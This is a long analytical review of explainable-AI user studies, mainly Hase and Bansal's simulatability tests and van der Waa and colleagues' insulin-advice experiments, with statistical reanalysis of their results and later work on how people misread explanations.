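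They ran two tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then reviewed the original 16 cases with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. They could not consult the explained cases while predicting.

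In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the case, then predicted the model's output for the altered version. They did this once without an explanation and once with one. The explanation stayed in view while they predicted, but it explained only the model's output for the original case.

Participants had to answer every item in both tests. Hase and Bansal also balanced the items, so that the model was wrong on half of them in the forward test and the alteration changed its output half the time in the counterfactual test. Their income model classified about 83% of people correctly, so someone who always knew the true answer would match the model about 83% of the time in a random sample, but only 50% of the time in a balanced one.

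Besides LIME and anchors, they tested explanations that compare a case with a similar known case (prototypes), explanations that list the edits needed to change the model's prediction (decision boundary), and a composite of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and second rounds. The first two result columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both datasets.

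| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 (reliable) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 (reliable) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

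Only two effects were statistically significant (p < 0.05), and neither involved anchors. Rules did not reliably help people on either dataset or in either kind of test, while feature weights, which rules were supposed to improve on, helped with the income data.

The counterfactual result for anchors is too imprecise to show that rules don't work. Its margin of error is about 8 points either way, so it is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of more than 13 points. The results also don't show that LIME is better than anchors, because one effect can be significant and another not even when the difference between them isn't reliable. The two positive results are shaky because the table contains twenty comparisons, and we would expect one to pass the test by chance even if no explanation had any effect.

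In the forward test, participants saw the 16 examples a second time with explanations, and no group saw them a second time without explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but practice might account for part of LIME's gain. If practice also helped the anchor group, the rules' true effect was even smaller than the measured one.

Hase and Bansal also had participants rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that participants predicted better when they gave higher ratings, but they stress that they had not ruled out a link. This is reason for caution about a poll in the Anchors study, in which 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them.

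### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is probably abstention. One can estimate what would have happened in the Anchors study if participants had been forced to answer, by supposing that they tossed a coin whenever they said "I don't know", like the reader in the earlier calculation of what a rule is worth. For one anchor on the income data, their overall accuracy would then be

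1.00 × 0.431 + 0.5 × 0.569 ≈ 0.72

The same calculation gives 54% without explanations, 73% after two anchors, 66% after one LIME explanation and 81% after two. On the reoffending data, it gives 71% without explanations, 62% after one anchor and 71% after two, compared with 77% after one LIME explanation and 64% after two. So the anchors still help a good deal on the first dataset, but their benefit disappears on the reoffending data. Real participants might guess better than chance, but the near-perfect precision in the original table clearly depends on people being free not to answer.

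In one of Hase and Bansal's test items, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The anchor no longer applied, but participants still had to choose a label. The model labelled the new version negative, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the explanation types were correct.

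Balancing the test items also made a difference. On the reoffending data, participants in the Anchors study matched the model in 83% of the cases they answered before seeing any explanation. With a baseline that high, it is hard to know how much of their later precision came from the rule and how much from what they already knew about reoffending.

Memory may explain some of the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues' participants had to remember at most two explanations, and possibly none, since the paper doesn't report whether the rules stayed on screen. Hase and Bansal's participants had to apply what they had learned from 16, which some said was difficult. In line with this, the gain from anchors was 5.7 points in the counterfactual test, where people could see the rule, and only 0.9 in the forward test, where they couldn't. But neither figure is reliable, and the two tests differ in other ways.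 Picking anchors with little overlap might also have taught people more, but Hase and Bansal decided against it because some of their other methods have no equivalent of coverage.

Differences between the participants are unlikely to be the explanation, because both studies used students with some technical training. This also means that neither study provides much evidence about patients or loan applicants. The small number of participants does matter. Hase and Bansal's 32 students completed 39 tests across ten combinations of dataset and explanation, or about four tests for each, so one unusually good or careless participant could noticeably shift a result.

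The two studies can therefore be reconciled. People can apply an anchor quickly and accurately to the cases it covers, but the average benefit will be small or absent in a test that includes other cases and requires an answer. The view that stated rules are enough is best supported when people have a short rule at hand that covers the case. An insulin user who needs to know tomorrow's dose may not have such a rule.

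### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have reused parts of Hase and Bansal's design, often for other kinds of explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) keeps the two rounds, one before and one after the explanations, and has both people and large language models make the predictions. A language model writes the explanations about its own behaviour, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rules that an algorithm extracts from outside the model. Baer and colleagues hid the classifier's output during their test phase, so that participants had to infer it from the explanation. They also point out that perfect accuracy may be unattainable, because random variation in an input can hide the relevant feature even from someone who applies the rule perfectly. A score of 80% may therefore understate how well a participant understands the rule.

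*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used a less strict test. Participants classified 20 texts from each of two datasets without help, then used an explanation to predict the model's output. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed to the possible classes, which may come close to revealing the answer. Every method was also right 80% to 90% of the time on these texts, so participants who could tell the correct class would usually match the model without any explanation.

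Human tests are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of people. In *ConSim* (2025), the language model receives a task description and examples of the original model's outputs, sometimes with explanations, and then predicts the outputs for new examples. Researchers can then compare many explanation methods at little cost. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict the outputs without using the explanations. A language model that can already tell a positive film review from a negative one may predict a sentiment classifier's outputs well whatever rule it is given. People can take the same shortcut, so Hase and Bansal made sure that guessing the correct label would predict the model's output no better than chance.

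## The insulin-advice experiments

The Anchors study and Hase and Bansal's test didn't give participants a rule for the foil, so they tested only half of a contrastive rule. Van der Waa and colleagues included the foil's rule. In their two experiments, healthy adults imagined having type 1 diabetes and took insulin advice from a computer system. The researchers expected rules to be enough for people to predict the system and concluded that they were not, but that conclusion is stronger than their data support.

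### What they expected

Van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with contrastive examples. From such examples, a reader might learn that the system advises a lower dose today at 8 degrees, that the same advice proved correct yesterday at 7 degrees, and that its advice of a normal dose proved correct two months ago at 31 degrees. The reader has to work out that the advice switches somewhere between 8 and 31 degrees, so the researchers expected examples to teach people less than rules.

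They also expected examples to have more *persuasive power* than rules, meaning the degree to which an explanation leads people to follow advice whether or not the advice is correct. Examples show past successes, which should give people confidence in the system, while a rule only describes how the system works and so should persuade them little.

Their last hypothesis was that understanding the system would improve people's decisions, while persuasion would make those decisions worse whenever the system was wrong. To separate these effects, they measured understanding in one experiment and persuasion in another, with different participants. They acknowledge that they therefore can't say whether someone who understands the system well is harder to persuade.

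### A system that followed written rules

The advice came from a system with fixed rules that van der Waa and colleagues invented, not from a trained model. They wrote the explanations themselves and revised them after comments from other researchers and interaction designers so that neither style would look better. The system always advised either a higher or a lower dose than usual.

Each situation listed the values of three out of nine factors. Six of the nine could affect the dose, and the other three were fillers. The first set of thresholds in the table counted as correct in both experiments. In Experiment II, the system followed the second set, so that it sometimes gave wrong advice.

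| Factor | Effect on the dose | Experiment I | Experiment II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | Lower | More than 1 unit | Same |
| Planned exercise | Lower | More than 17 minutes | More than 20 minutes |
| Physical health | Lower | Diarrhoea and nausea | Same |
| Hours slept | Higher | Fewer than 6 | Same |
| Temperature | Higher | Above 26 °C | Above 31 °C |
| Expected tension | Higher | Above 3 (a little tense) | Above 4 (quite tense) |
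| Water, caffeine, mood | None | – | – |

These were favourable conditions for rules. The explanations came from people who knew exactly how the system worked, so they had none of the errors a surrogate tree introduces. The system had only two possible outputs, so the foil was always the other output. If people can't predict even this system from its rules, they will probably find it harder to predict a trained model from rules that are only approximately right.

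The paper doesn't specify what the system does when the rules for two factors give different advice, as they would for someone who slept five hours and plans half an hour of exercise. If such conflicts came up in the prediction test, even participants who knew all six rules had to guess.

### Experiment I: naming the factor and predicting the advice

Forty-five people took part, fifteen in each of three groups: rules, examples and no explanation. They were aged 18 to 64, with education ranging from lower vocational school to university, so they resembled potential patients more than the technically trained students in the earlier studies did. The researchers excluded people with diabetes because their knowledge of the disease varies and some hold misconceptions about it. Across the two experiments, 16 participants had a friend or close relative with diabetes, although the instructions ruled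 this out. The researchers kept them because these participants did no better than the others on questions about diabetes.

Participants began with a learning phase of 18 situations in random order. For each one, they read the three factor values and the system's advice, followed by an explanation unless they were in the control group. They then chose a higher or lower dose and received no feedback. Nobody asked them to concentrate on the explanations or told them what the learning phase was for.

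They then saw 30 new situations, this time without advice or explanations. For each one, they predicted what the system would advise (forward simulation) and picked the factor they thought would determine the advice. Afterwards they answered eight questions rating their own understanding of the system.

Each *p*-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if *p* is below .05.

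| Measure | All three groups | Rules vs none | Rules vs examples | Examples vs none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the decisive factor | < .001 | < .001 | < .001 | .796 |
| Predicting the advice | .264 | – | – | – |
| Self-rated understanding | .002 | .001 | .072 | .283 |

People who had read rules were clearly better at naming the decisive factor than people in either of the other groups. The control group already named it correctly nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. But neither the rules nor the examples significantly improved predictions.

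People who had read rules also rated their understanding of the system higher than the control group did, but not significantly higher than people who had read examples. Across all participants, self-rated understanding was not significantly correlated with either correct predictions (−0.007) or success at naming the factor (0.19).

People who saw explanations were better at naming the deciding factor but no better at predicting the advice. One possible reason is that they needed the explanations less for prediction than for naming the factor. Everyone saw the same 18 pieces of advice, so participants without explanations could still notice that the system tended to advise a higher dose after a short night. But they were never shown which factor had decided the advice, which is what the second question asked.

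People can also predict correctly from a mistaken theory, as some of Baer and colleagues' participants did. Suppose a new situation has five hours of sleep, four cups of coffee and a good mood. Someone who wrongly believes that coffee raises the dose will predict "higher", and so will someone who remembers the rule about sleep. Only their answers to the question about the factor will differ. And because the prediction question has two possible answers, someone who guesses will be right about half the time. It was therefore probably a less sensitive measure of what the rules had taught people than the question about the factor.

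Van der Waa and colleagues offer two reasons for the result. The first is that the situations may have been so intuitive that explanations could add little. They cite the control group's score of 70% as support, but that score is for naming the factor, a task where rules helped a great deal. It doesn't show that the control group's predictions had little room for improvement. Their second reason comes from conversations after the experiment, in which most participants in the two explanation groups mentioned difficulty applying what they had read to new situations, and several wanted to know the rationale. No group received a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether one would have helped.

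### A printing error in the main result

The result for prediction also contains an error. Van der Waa and colleagues compared the three groups using an analysis of variance, which calculates the ratio (*F*) of the variation between the groups' averages to the variation among people within each group. Partial eta squared (η² below) is the share of the variation in scores associated with the type of explanation people received.

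| | *F* (2 and 42 degrees of freedom) | *p* | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the factor, as printed | 14.816 | < .001 | .414 |
| Predicting the advice, as printed | 14.816 | .264 | .414 |
| Predicting the advice, recalculated from *p* | 1.38 | .264 | .061 |

The paper prints the same *F* and the same effect size for both measures, but with very different *p*-values. This is impossible, because *F* and the degrees of freedom (which depend on the number of groups and participants) determine *p*. With three groups and 45 people, the relationship is simple:

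*p* = (1 + *F*/21)^(−21) = (1 − η²)^21

An *F* of 14.816 gives a *p* of about 0.00001, which fits the result for naming the factor but not the one for prediction. Working backwards from *p* = .264 gives

*F* = 21 × (0.264^(−1/21) − 1) ≈ 21 × 0.0655 ≈ 1.38

η² = 1 − 0.264^(1/21) ≈ 0.061

Someone most likely copied the *F* and the effect size from the line above. Two separate measures are very unlikely to produce the same *F* to three decimal places, and the paper's discussion treats the result for prediction as non-significant, which agrees with the *p*-value. The other one-way tests in the paper pass the same check once the formula allows for the participant missing from each.

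The paper also contains smaller errors. The combined test of both measures has an *F* of 6.675 and an effect size of .246, which imply a Wilks' lambda of about .57, but the paper reports .450. It also describes a test for unequal variation within the groups as "not significant" at *p* = .017, which is significant. Neither error reverses a finding, but a reader who accepts the printed .414 will believe that explanations had a very large effect on prediction and that this effect did not reach significance.

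The corrected figure is small. Even if the explanations had no effect, chance differences between the groups would produce a partial eta squared of 2/44, or about .045, on average, which is only slightly below the observed .061.

### What fifteen people per group can show

However, as with anchors in Hase and Bansal's test, the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that rules had no effect. The data may have been too insensitive to detect one, and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that the *p*-value is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

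How sensitive an experiment is depends mainly on the number of participants. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning that they would get a significant result in 80% of repetitions if the effect were real and had a given size. They often express the size in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. For a comparison of two groups of fifteen, the difference that gives 80% power is approximately

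2.8 × √(2/15) ≈ 1.02 standard deviations

The 2.8 combines the usual threshold for significance (1.96) with the margin needed to pass it 80% of the time (0.84). Here is the same calculation for other differences:

| True difference (standard deviations) | Chance of detecting it with 15 per group | People needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 392 |
| 0.4 | 19% | 98 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 63 |
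| 0.8 | 59% | 25 |
| 1.0 | 78% | 16 |

Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, takes 0.4 standard deviations as a good first estimate of the smallest difference worth looking for in psychology. He warns that studies comparing separate groups of people need 100, 200 or even more participants. If rules improved prediction by that much, an experiment with fifteen people per group would fail to detect the improvement about four times out of five.

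If everyone had a 70% chance of predicting each of the 30 situations correctly, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Real differences between people would usually increase this. So if rules raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, a worthwhile gain for a patient, this experiment would most likely have failed to detect it.

The paper charts the groups' average predictions without giving the figures, but one can estimate how large a difference would fit its *p*-value. If the people who had read rules did best and the other two groups were level, a partial eta squared of .061 corresponds to a lead of about 0.5 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.2, so it includes both no benefit and a very large one.

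Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, describes methods that can provide evidence that a meaningful effect is absent. In one of them, the equivalence test, researchers first decide how small a difference must be to count as negligible, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. The insulin experiment was too small to pass such a test. Even if two of its groups had scored exactly the same, the 90% interval normally used in this test would have extended about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction, so it would not have excluded a benefit of half a standard deviation.

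If the examples group and the control group were about equally good at naming the factor, as the *p* of .796 roughly suggests, a partial eta squared of .414 means that people who had read rules were ahead by about 1.8 standard deviations. An experiment of this size can detect an effect that large, and prediction is unlikely to have improved by nearly as much. The experiment is therefore quite good evidence that rules taught people which factor mattered much more than they taught them to predict the advice. How much rules helped with prediction is unclear.

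The same caution applies to the link between the two abilities. Among people who had read rules, those who named more factors correctly also tended to predict better, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation was not significant (*p* = .066), and with only fifteen people its true value could be anything from about zero to 0.8. A strong link would fit the view that stated rules are enough, since the people who had learned the rules would be the ones who could use them. Van der Waa and colleagues take the lack of significant correlations as a sign that the experiment may have had too little power, but they don't extend this worry to the prediction result.

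Small samples without a stated justification are common in this field. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and 2022. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 88.1% reported no power analysis. Across all 220, 68.2% drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general. The insulin paper also reports no power analysis and draws a general conclusion. Its limitations section warns against generalising, but in the discussion the researchers say they have shown that contrastive if-then rules "are not sufficient to predict system behavior".

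### How much chance people had to learn the rules

Prediction might also have failed to improve because people had little opportunity to learn. If each of the six active factors decided the advice equally often, participants saw each one do so about three times in the 18 learning situations. From those few cases, they had to learn which way the factor moves the dose and where its threshold lies, without confusing it with the other five. They also had no particular reason to try, since nobody had told them they would later have to predict the system.

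Van der Waa and colleagues concede that they can't be certain the learning phase was long enough. They think a longer one would have produced even stronger effects, especially for examples, because inferring a boundary from examples takes time. If so, the result for prediction may be due more to practice being limited to 18 brief encounters than to the rules. They also mention that the test was long enough for people to keep learning during it, but they did not analyse this learning.

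The presentation may also have caused some confusion, because the explanations highlighted a factor on the screen and several participants said they did not know what the highlight meant. The highlight alone seems unlikely to have taught people which factor was decisive, because participants in both explanation groups mentioned it, but only those who had read rules became better at naming the factor.

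The system's advice in Experiment I was always correct by the researchers' own rules, but participants, who had received no information about its accuracy, estimated on average that it was right 75% of the time. Nobody's estimate exceeded 90%. The researchers suspect that people naturally tend to distrust such advice, which may have lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding. Distrust could conceivably have affected predictions too, if some participants answered with the dose they considered sensible instead of the one they expected from the system.

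The experiment provides no evidence that people can predict a system from contrastive rules, even though the rules were accurate and the system was simple. But it tested only whether people can pick up six rules in passing and use them later without seeing them. The results may not apply to an insulin user who reads a rule every day for months or can look it up before a meal.

### Experiment II: following the advice

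In the second experiment, another 45 people, again in three groups of fifteen, saw the system's advice and had to choose the correct dose rather than predict what the system would do. The system was right 66.7% of the time.

In the learning phase, participants saw 18 situations with advice, and two of the groups also saw explanations. After each decision, participants found out whether it was correct. The system was right in 12 situations and wrong in 6. In the test phase, participants saw 30 new situations with advice and the same kind of explanation as before. Van der Waa and colleagues measured persuasive power by how often participants followed the advice, and also counted how often they chose the correct dose.

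Telling good advice from bad was difficult. The system's rules differed from the true ones in only three thresholds, so its errors came from values in a few narrow bands. For temperature, the true threshold was 26 degrees, but the system's rule put it at 31. At 28 degrees, a rule-based explanation could describe the system accurately and still mislead someone about the dose, because no explanation mentioned the true threshold. Participants could work out the true thresholds only from the feedback, and with six errors spread over three thresholds, they had about two chances to notice each difference.

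Both kinds of explanation led people to follow the advice more often than the control group did:

| Comparison | Following the advice |
|---|---|
| All three groups | *p* < .001, partial η² = .361 |
| Examples vs none | *p* < .001 |
| Rules vs none | *p* = .049 |
| Rules vs examples | *p* = .068 |

The result for examples is fairly solid, but the result for rules is fragile. It is only just significant, and the analysis excludes one participant in the rules group, who followed the advice just 33.3% of the time. Van der Waa and colleagues report that excluding this person affected the outcome, but they don't give the result with the person included. If the rest of the group followed the advice 80% of the time, for example, including this person would lower the group's average by about 3 points and increase the variation within the group. Either change would weaken the evidence for a difference.

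Researchers often exclude extreme scores, and this participant may have misunderstood the task. But the experiment was measuring persuasion, and someone who reads the explanations and still rejects most of the advice has not been persuaded. So there is some evidence that rules persuade people, though less than the paper's conclusion suggests. A *p* of .068 with groups of this size leaves open whether rules persuade people less than examples do.

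Explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions (*p* = .192, partial eta squared .077). Both styles produced small gains, and the gain from examples was slightly larger. Fifteen people per group are again too few to rule out a real improvement. The groups also did not differ significantly in how people rated their own ability to tell when the system was right (*p* = .069), and these ratings did not correlate significantly with their actual decisions.

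### Whether people followed wrong advice more often

The paper concludes that explanations made people follow advice more often "even when incorrect". Its test counts all 30 situations together, so this is not what the researchers measured directly. It does follow from their figures with a little algebra. Let *F* now stand for the share of all advice that people follow, and *C* for the share of their decisions that are correct. Since the system was right two-thirds of the time and there were only two doses to choose from, the share of *wrong* advice that people follow is

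½ + 1.5 × (*F* − *C*)

If an explanation raises how often people follow the advice (*F*) by more than it raises how often they decide correctly (*C*), they must be following more of the wrong advice. Following went up significantly in both groups, while correct decisions improved only slightly, so the paper's conclusion is probably right, at least for example-based explanations.

The same reasoning suggests a dull explanation for the slight improvement in decisions. Imagine an explanation that tells people nothing about when the system errs, but makes them 12 percentage points more likely to follow any advice. They would gain 12 points in the two-thirds of cases where the system is right and lose 12 points in the remaining third. Overall, their decisions would improve by

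12 × 2/3 − 12 × 1/3 = 4 points

People can thus make slightly better decisions just by trusting a system that is usually right. Examples led people to follow the system's advice most often and also produced the largest gain in correct decisions, as one would expect if persuasion caused both. If the system were wrong more often than right, the same explanations would make decisions worse.

### Later evidence on persuasion

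More recent studies of other kinds of explanation have found similar effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave people advice from an AI system with or without explanations in ordinary language. When the advice was right, explanations raised the rate at which people followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which was not a significant difference. The explanations improved performance overall, but the paper cautions that this does not show that they help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ reliably between correct and incorrect advice.

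In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and could then switch to the AI's suggestion. Text explanations convinced participants without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. These participants switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and they had been wrong, and in 73.3% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Experienced participants were harder to convince, and with text explanations they switched to a correct suggestion only 51.1% of the time. Bar charts misled them most often, in 59.0% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

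The size of the effect in the insulin experiment is probably exaggerated, because a small study only gets a significant result when the difference in its sample happens to be large. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an analysis whose degrees of freedom imply about 320 participants. The type of explanation also affected how often they followed an AI's predictions (*p* = .03), but the partial eta squared was only .03, compared with .361 in the insulin experiment. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than with none, and the effect tapered off as the wording became more forceful.

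The tasks and explanations differed too much to compare these numbers directly, and none of the three later studies used contrastive rules. Still, together the studies make it more plausible that many kinds of explanation increase people's willingness to follow advice, usually modestly. The only evidence for contrastive rules in particular is still one comparison with a *p* of .049, after excluding a participant who had mostly ignored the advice.

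## The case that a contrastive rule leaves out the rationale

Van der Waa and colleagues expected rules to be enough, but found no reliable improvement in people's predictions. They attributed this mainly to the missing rationale. In their view, a contrastive explanation gives details that matter for a single decision. To predict further decisions, people need an overall causal model of how the system behaves, and a threshold only shows a correlation between an input and an output. The researchers therefore planned to look for methods that trace a system's reasoning rather than its decision boundary.

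### What participants said afterwards

The idea came partly from conversations after the experiment, in which participants said they had difficulty applying the explanations and asked why a rule held. Several also said the explanations were useful but lacked a causal rationale.

Remarks like these are weak evidence. The paper doesn't give exact numbers or the questions that prompted the remarks, and participants' opinions of their own understanding barely correlated with how well they predicted. What they wanted also depended on what they already had. Several people who received no explanations wanted them, and one wanted the system's rules, while people who received explanations wanted reasons. People given reasons might have asked for something else.

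People who read examples had the same difficulty as people who read rules, so the difficulty may have little to do with rules in particular. Someone who had forgotten the thresholds might also say they had difficulty applying them. The remarks are a good reason to test whether a rationale helps, but they can't show that its absence caused the poor predictions.

### Two models with the same explanation

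A logical argument also supports this case, and it doesn't depend on what participants said. Suppose two insulin systems consider only temperature and planned exercise. Model A advises a higher dose above 26 degrees and a lower dose otherwise. Model B advises a higher dose if the temperature is above 26 degrees and the user plans at most 17 minutes of exercise, and a lower dose otherwise.

| | At most 17 minutes of exercise | More than 17 minutes |
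|---|---|---|
| Above 26 °C | A: higher; B: higher | A: higher; B: lower |
| 26 °C or below | A: lower; B: lower | A: lower; B: lower |

At 28 degrees, both models advise a higher dose for a user who plans 10 minutes of exercise, and the same explanation is true of both. The dose is higher because the temperature is above 26 degrees, and it would have been lower at 26 or below. The next day is just as hot, but the user plans 30 minutes of exercise. Model A still advises a higher dose, while model B advises a lower one. Even a user who remembers the explanation perfectly can't tell which advice to expect, because the explanation was true of both models.

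A foil tree can produce this explanation without making an error. If the tree for model B splits on exercise first, the paths to the fact and the foil both include "at most 17 minutes", so the method deletes that condition. If the tree splits on temperature first, the nearest foil-leaf is the one for longer exercise, so the explanation gives exercise instead of temperature. LORE would keep both conditions because it reports whole paths.

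Adding the rule's precision would help only a little. For model B, the precision of "above 26 degrees, higher dose" is the share of hot days on which the user plans 17 minutes of exercise or less. If the precision were 50%, the user would know not to rely on the rule, but wouldn't know on which days it fails.

### When two rules conflict

The explanation of model B omits a condition. A user can also know every condition and still not know how the rules combine. In the system that van der Waa and colleagues invented, three factors can lower the dose and three can raise it. At 28 degrees with 30 minutes of planned exercise, the temperature rule calls for a higher dose and the exercise rule for a lower one. The paper doesn't specify which rule wins, and there are several possibilities:

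| How the system settles conflicts | 28 °C, 30 minutes of exercise | The same, after 5 hours of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise takes priority | Lower | Lower |
| Temperature takes priority | Higher | Higher |
| The majority of rules wins | Tie | Higher |

All three systems give the same advice on days when only one rule applies, so even months of explanations from those days wouldn't show a user what happens when the rules conflict. An explanation from a single hot day with a long run would be more informative. If the system advised a lower dose and cited exercise, a user who already knew the temperature rule could infer that exercise outweighs temperature, at least when no other rule applies.

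How much this matters depends on how often rules conflict. If the researchers had drawn the three factors in each situation at random from the nine, and each of the six active factors met its condition half the time, about 16% of situations, or roughly five of the 30 in the test, would have contained a conflict. They may have avoided such situations, since they asked participants to name a single decisive factor. Designers of real systems can't always avoid them. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' decision sets, the tie-breaking procedure and the default output together decided up to 22% of cases.

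### Three things people call a rationale

Someone who asks for the rationale of a rule may want to know how the model's rules interact, such as that model B's temperature rule depends on exercise. They may also want to know a causal mechanism in the world. For example, muscles use more glucose during exercise, so a person who plans a run may need less insulin. Or they may want the designer's justification, such as that a higher dose before a long run could cause dangerously low blood sugar.

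To predict a model, a person needs to know how its rules interact, and knowing the underlying mechanism helps only as far as the model follows it. In the second insulin experiment, the correct dose was lower for anyone who planned more than 17 minutes of exercise, but the system applied its exercise rule only above 20 minutes. Someone who knew the correct threshold would therefore wrongly expect the system to apply the rule at 18 minutes. Knowing the mechanism can help a person remember that exercise lowers the dose, but they can't work out the system's threshold from it.

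A justification helps users judge whether to accept the advice, but it helps them predict the advice only if the model does what its designers intended. A trained model's threshold may have no justification, because it came from the training data and nobody chose it. The designers can explain why they used that data, but perhaps not why the model switches at 17 minutes rather than 25.

Van der Waa and colleagues use the word "rationale" loosely. Their "overall causal model" of the system's behaviour describes how its rules work together, but participants who asked why a rule held may have wanted to know about the body. Explaining the physiology might have satisfied those participants without improving their predictions.

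### How readers fill the gaps

A careful reader would notice that the temperature rule leaves open what happens on a day with a long run, but many people overlook this kind of gap. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of either a decision tree or a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features. The explanations matched the models exactly, so inaccuracy could not have caused any misunderstanding.

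For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". They did worse on the open statements, and those who got these wrong were more confident than those who got them right. Participants understood charts of feature importance relatively well, but the charts misled them more often than counterfactuals or the full structure of the model, which were harder to understand.

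Three of these researchers later studied how such mistakes arise. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning. They used a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit from 0 to 100, based on six features. An applicant called Alex had scored 31 and needed 50. Participants saw three explanations of his score, one at a time:

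- *Feature importance* gave the amount by which each of his current values had raised or lowered the score.
- A *counterfactual* gave the smallest set of changes that would lead to a different outcome.
- *Response curves* showed how his score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the interviewers asked which three features had mattered most, whether a particular value had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if that value rose, and what he could change to reach 50. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four questions, but participants seldom noticed when the information they needed was missing.

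| Explanation | Conclusion it doesn't support | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The features that need to change mattered most to the score | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 4 |
| Feature importance | A feature's contribution shows what would happen if it increased | 4 |
| Response curves | The size or shape of a curve shows how much the feature mattered | 9 |
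| Response curves | The position on the curve shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 6 |
| Response curves | The same trends hold for other applicants | 9 |

The counterfactual is the closest of the three to a contrastive rule. An insulin user who made the same mistake might conclude from the temperature contrast that temperature generally matters most to the system.

The interviewers also asked participants to predict a second applicant's score using only Alex's explanations. All nine applied the trends in his response curves to other applicants, assuming that the model treats everyone the same way. Xuan and colleagues don't report how accurate the predictions were, so it is unclear how much harm this did.

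The assumption that one user's trend holds for other users is sometimes correct. In model A, the response curve for temperature has a step at 26 degrees for every user. In model B, the curve has that step for someone who plans 10 minutes of exercise but is flat for someone who plans 30. Only model B could produce the flat curve, but either model could produce the curve with the step, so someone who sees the step can't tell whether the same trend holds for other users.

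All nine participants also assumed that they could add up the effects of changing several features. Xuan and colleagues count the combined effect as something response curves can show, but the sum may be wrong if features interact. In model B, for instance, lowering the temperature from 28 to 20 degrees changes the advice to a lower dose, and so does increasing exercise from 10 to 30 minutes. Making both changes has the same effect as making either one.

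More information didn't reliably correct these mistakes. When participants saw all three explanations side by side, they often relied on a favourite and took any agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also left many mistakes uncorrected, because it didn't say why the original explanation couldn't answer the question.

The chatbot *Explanation Navigator* does point this out, then provides an explanation that can answer the question. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) earlier proposed pairing explanations for a similar purpose, after identifying what each one leaves unspecified.

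Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people in six groups. Half the groups saw feature importance and half saw response curves, so the online study included neither rules nor counterfactuals. For each type of explanation, one group got no further help, one used a chatbot that explained only the limits of what was on the screen, and one used the full chatbot.

After looking at two sample applicants, participants answered ten questions about two new applicants. They could see the explanations for the new applicants but couldn't use the chatbot. For six of the ten questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants chose it.

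| Help received beforehand | Feature importance | Response curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full chatbot | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Someone answering at random would choose "cannot tell" about a quarter of the time. People without help did little or no better, even though the instructions asked everyone to judge whether the explanation contained enough information.

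The chatbots didn't simply teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often. On questions that feature importance could answer, accuracy rose from 67.6% without help to 80.4% with the full chatbot. However, people in the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, and their instructions encouraged them to look for the explanation's limits. Some of the improvement may come from this extra attention. (The overall scores in the paper don't all fit these figures. With four answerable questions and six unanswerable ones, 67.6% and 28.7% give an average of 44.3%, but the paper prints 49.3%.)

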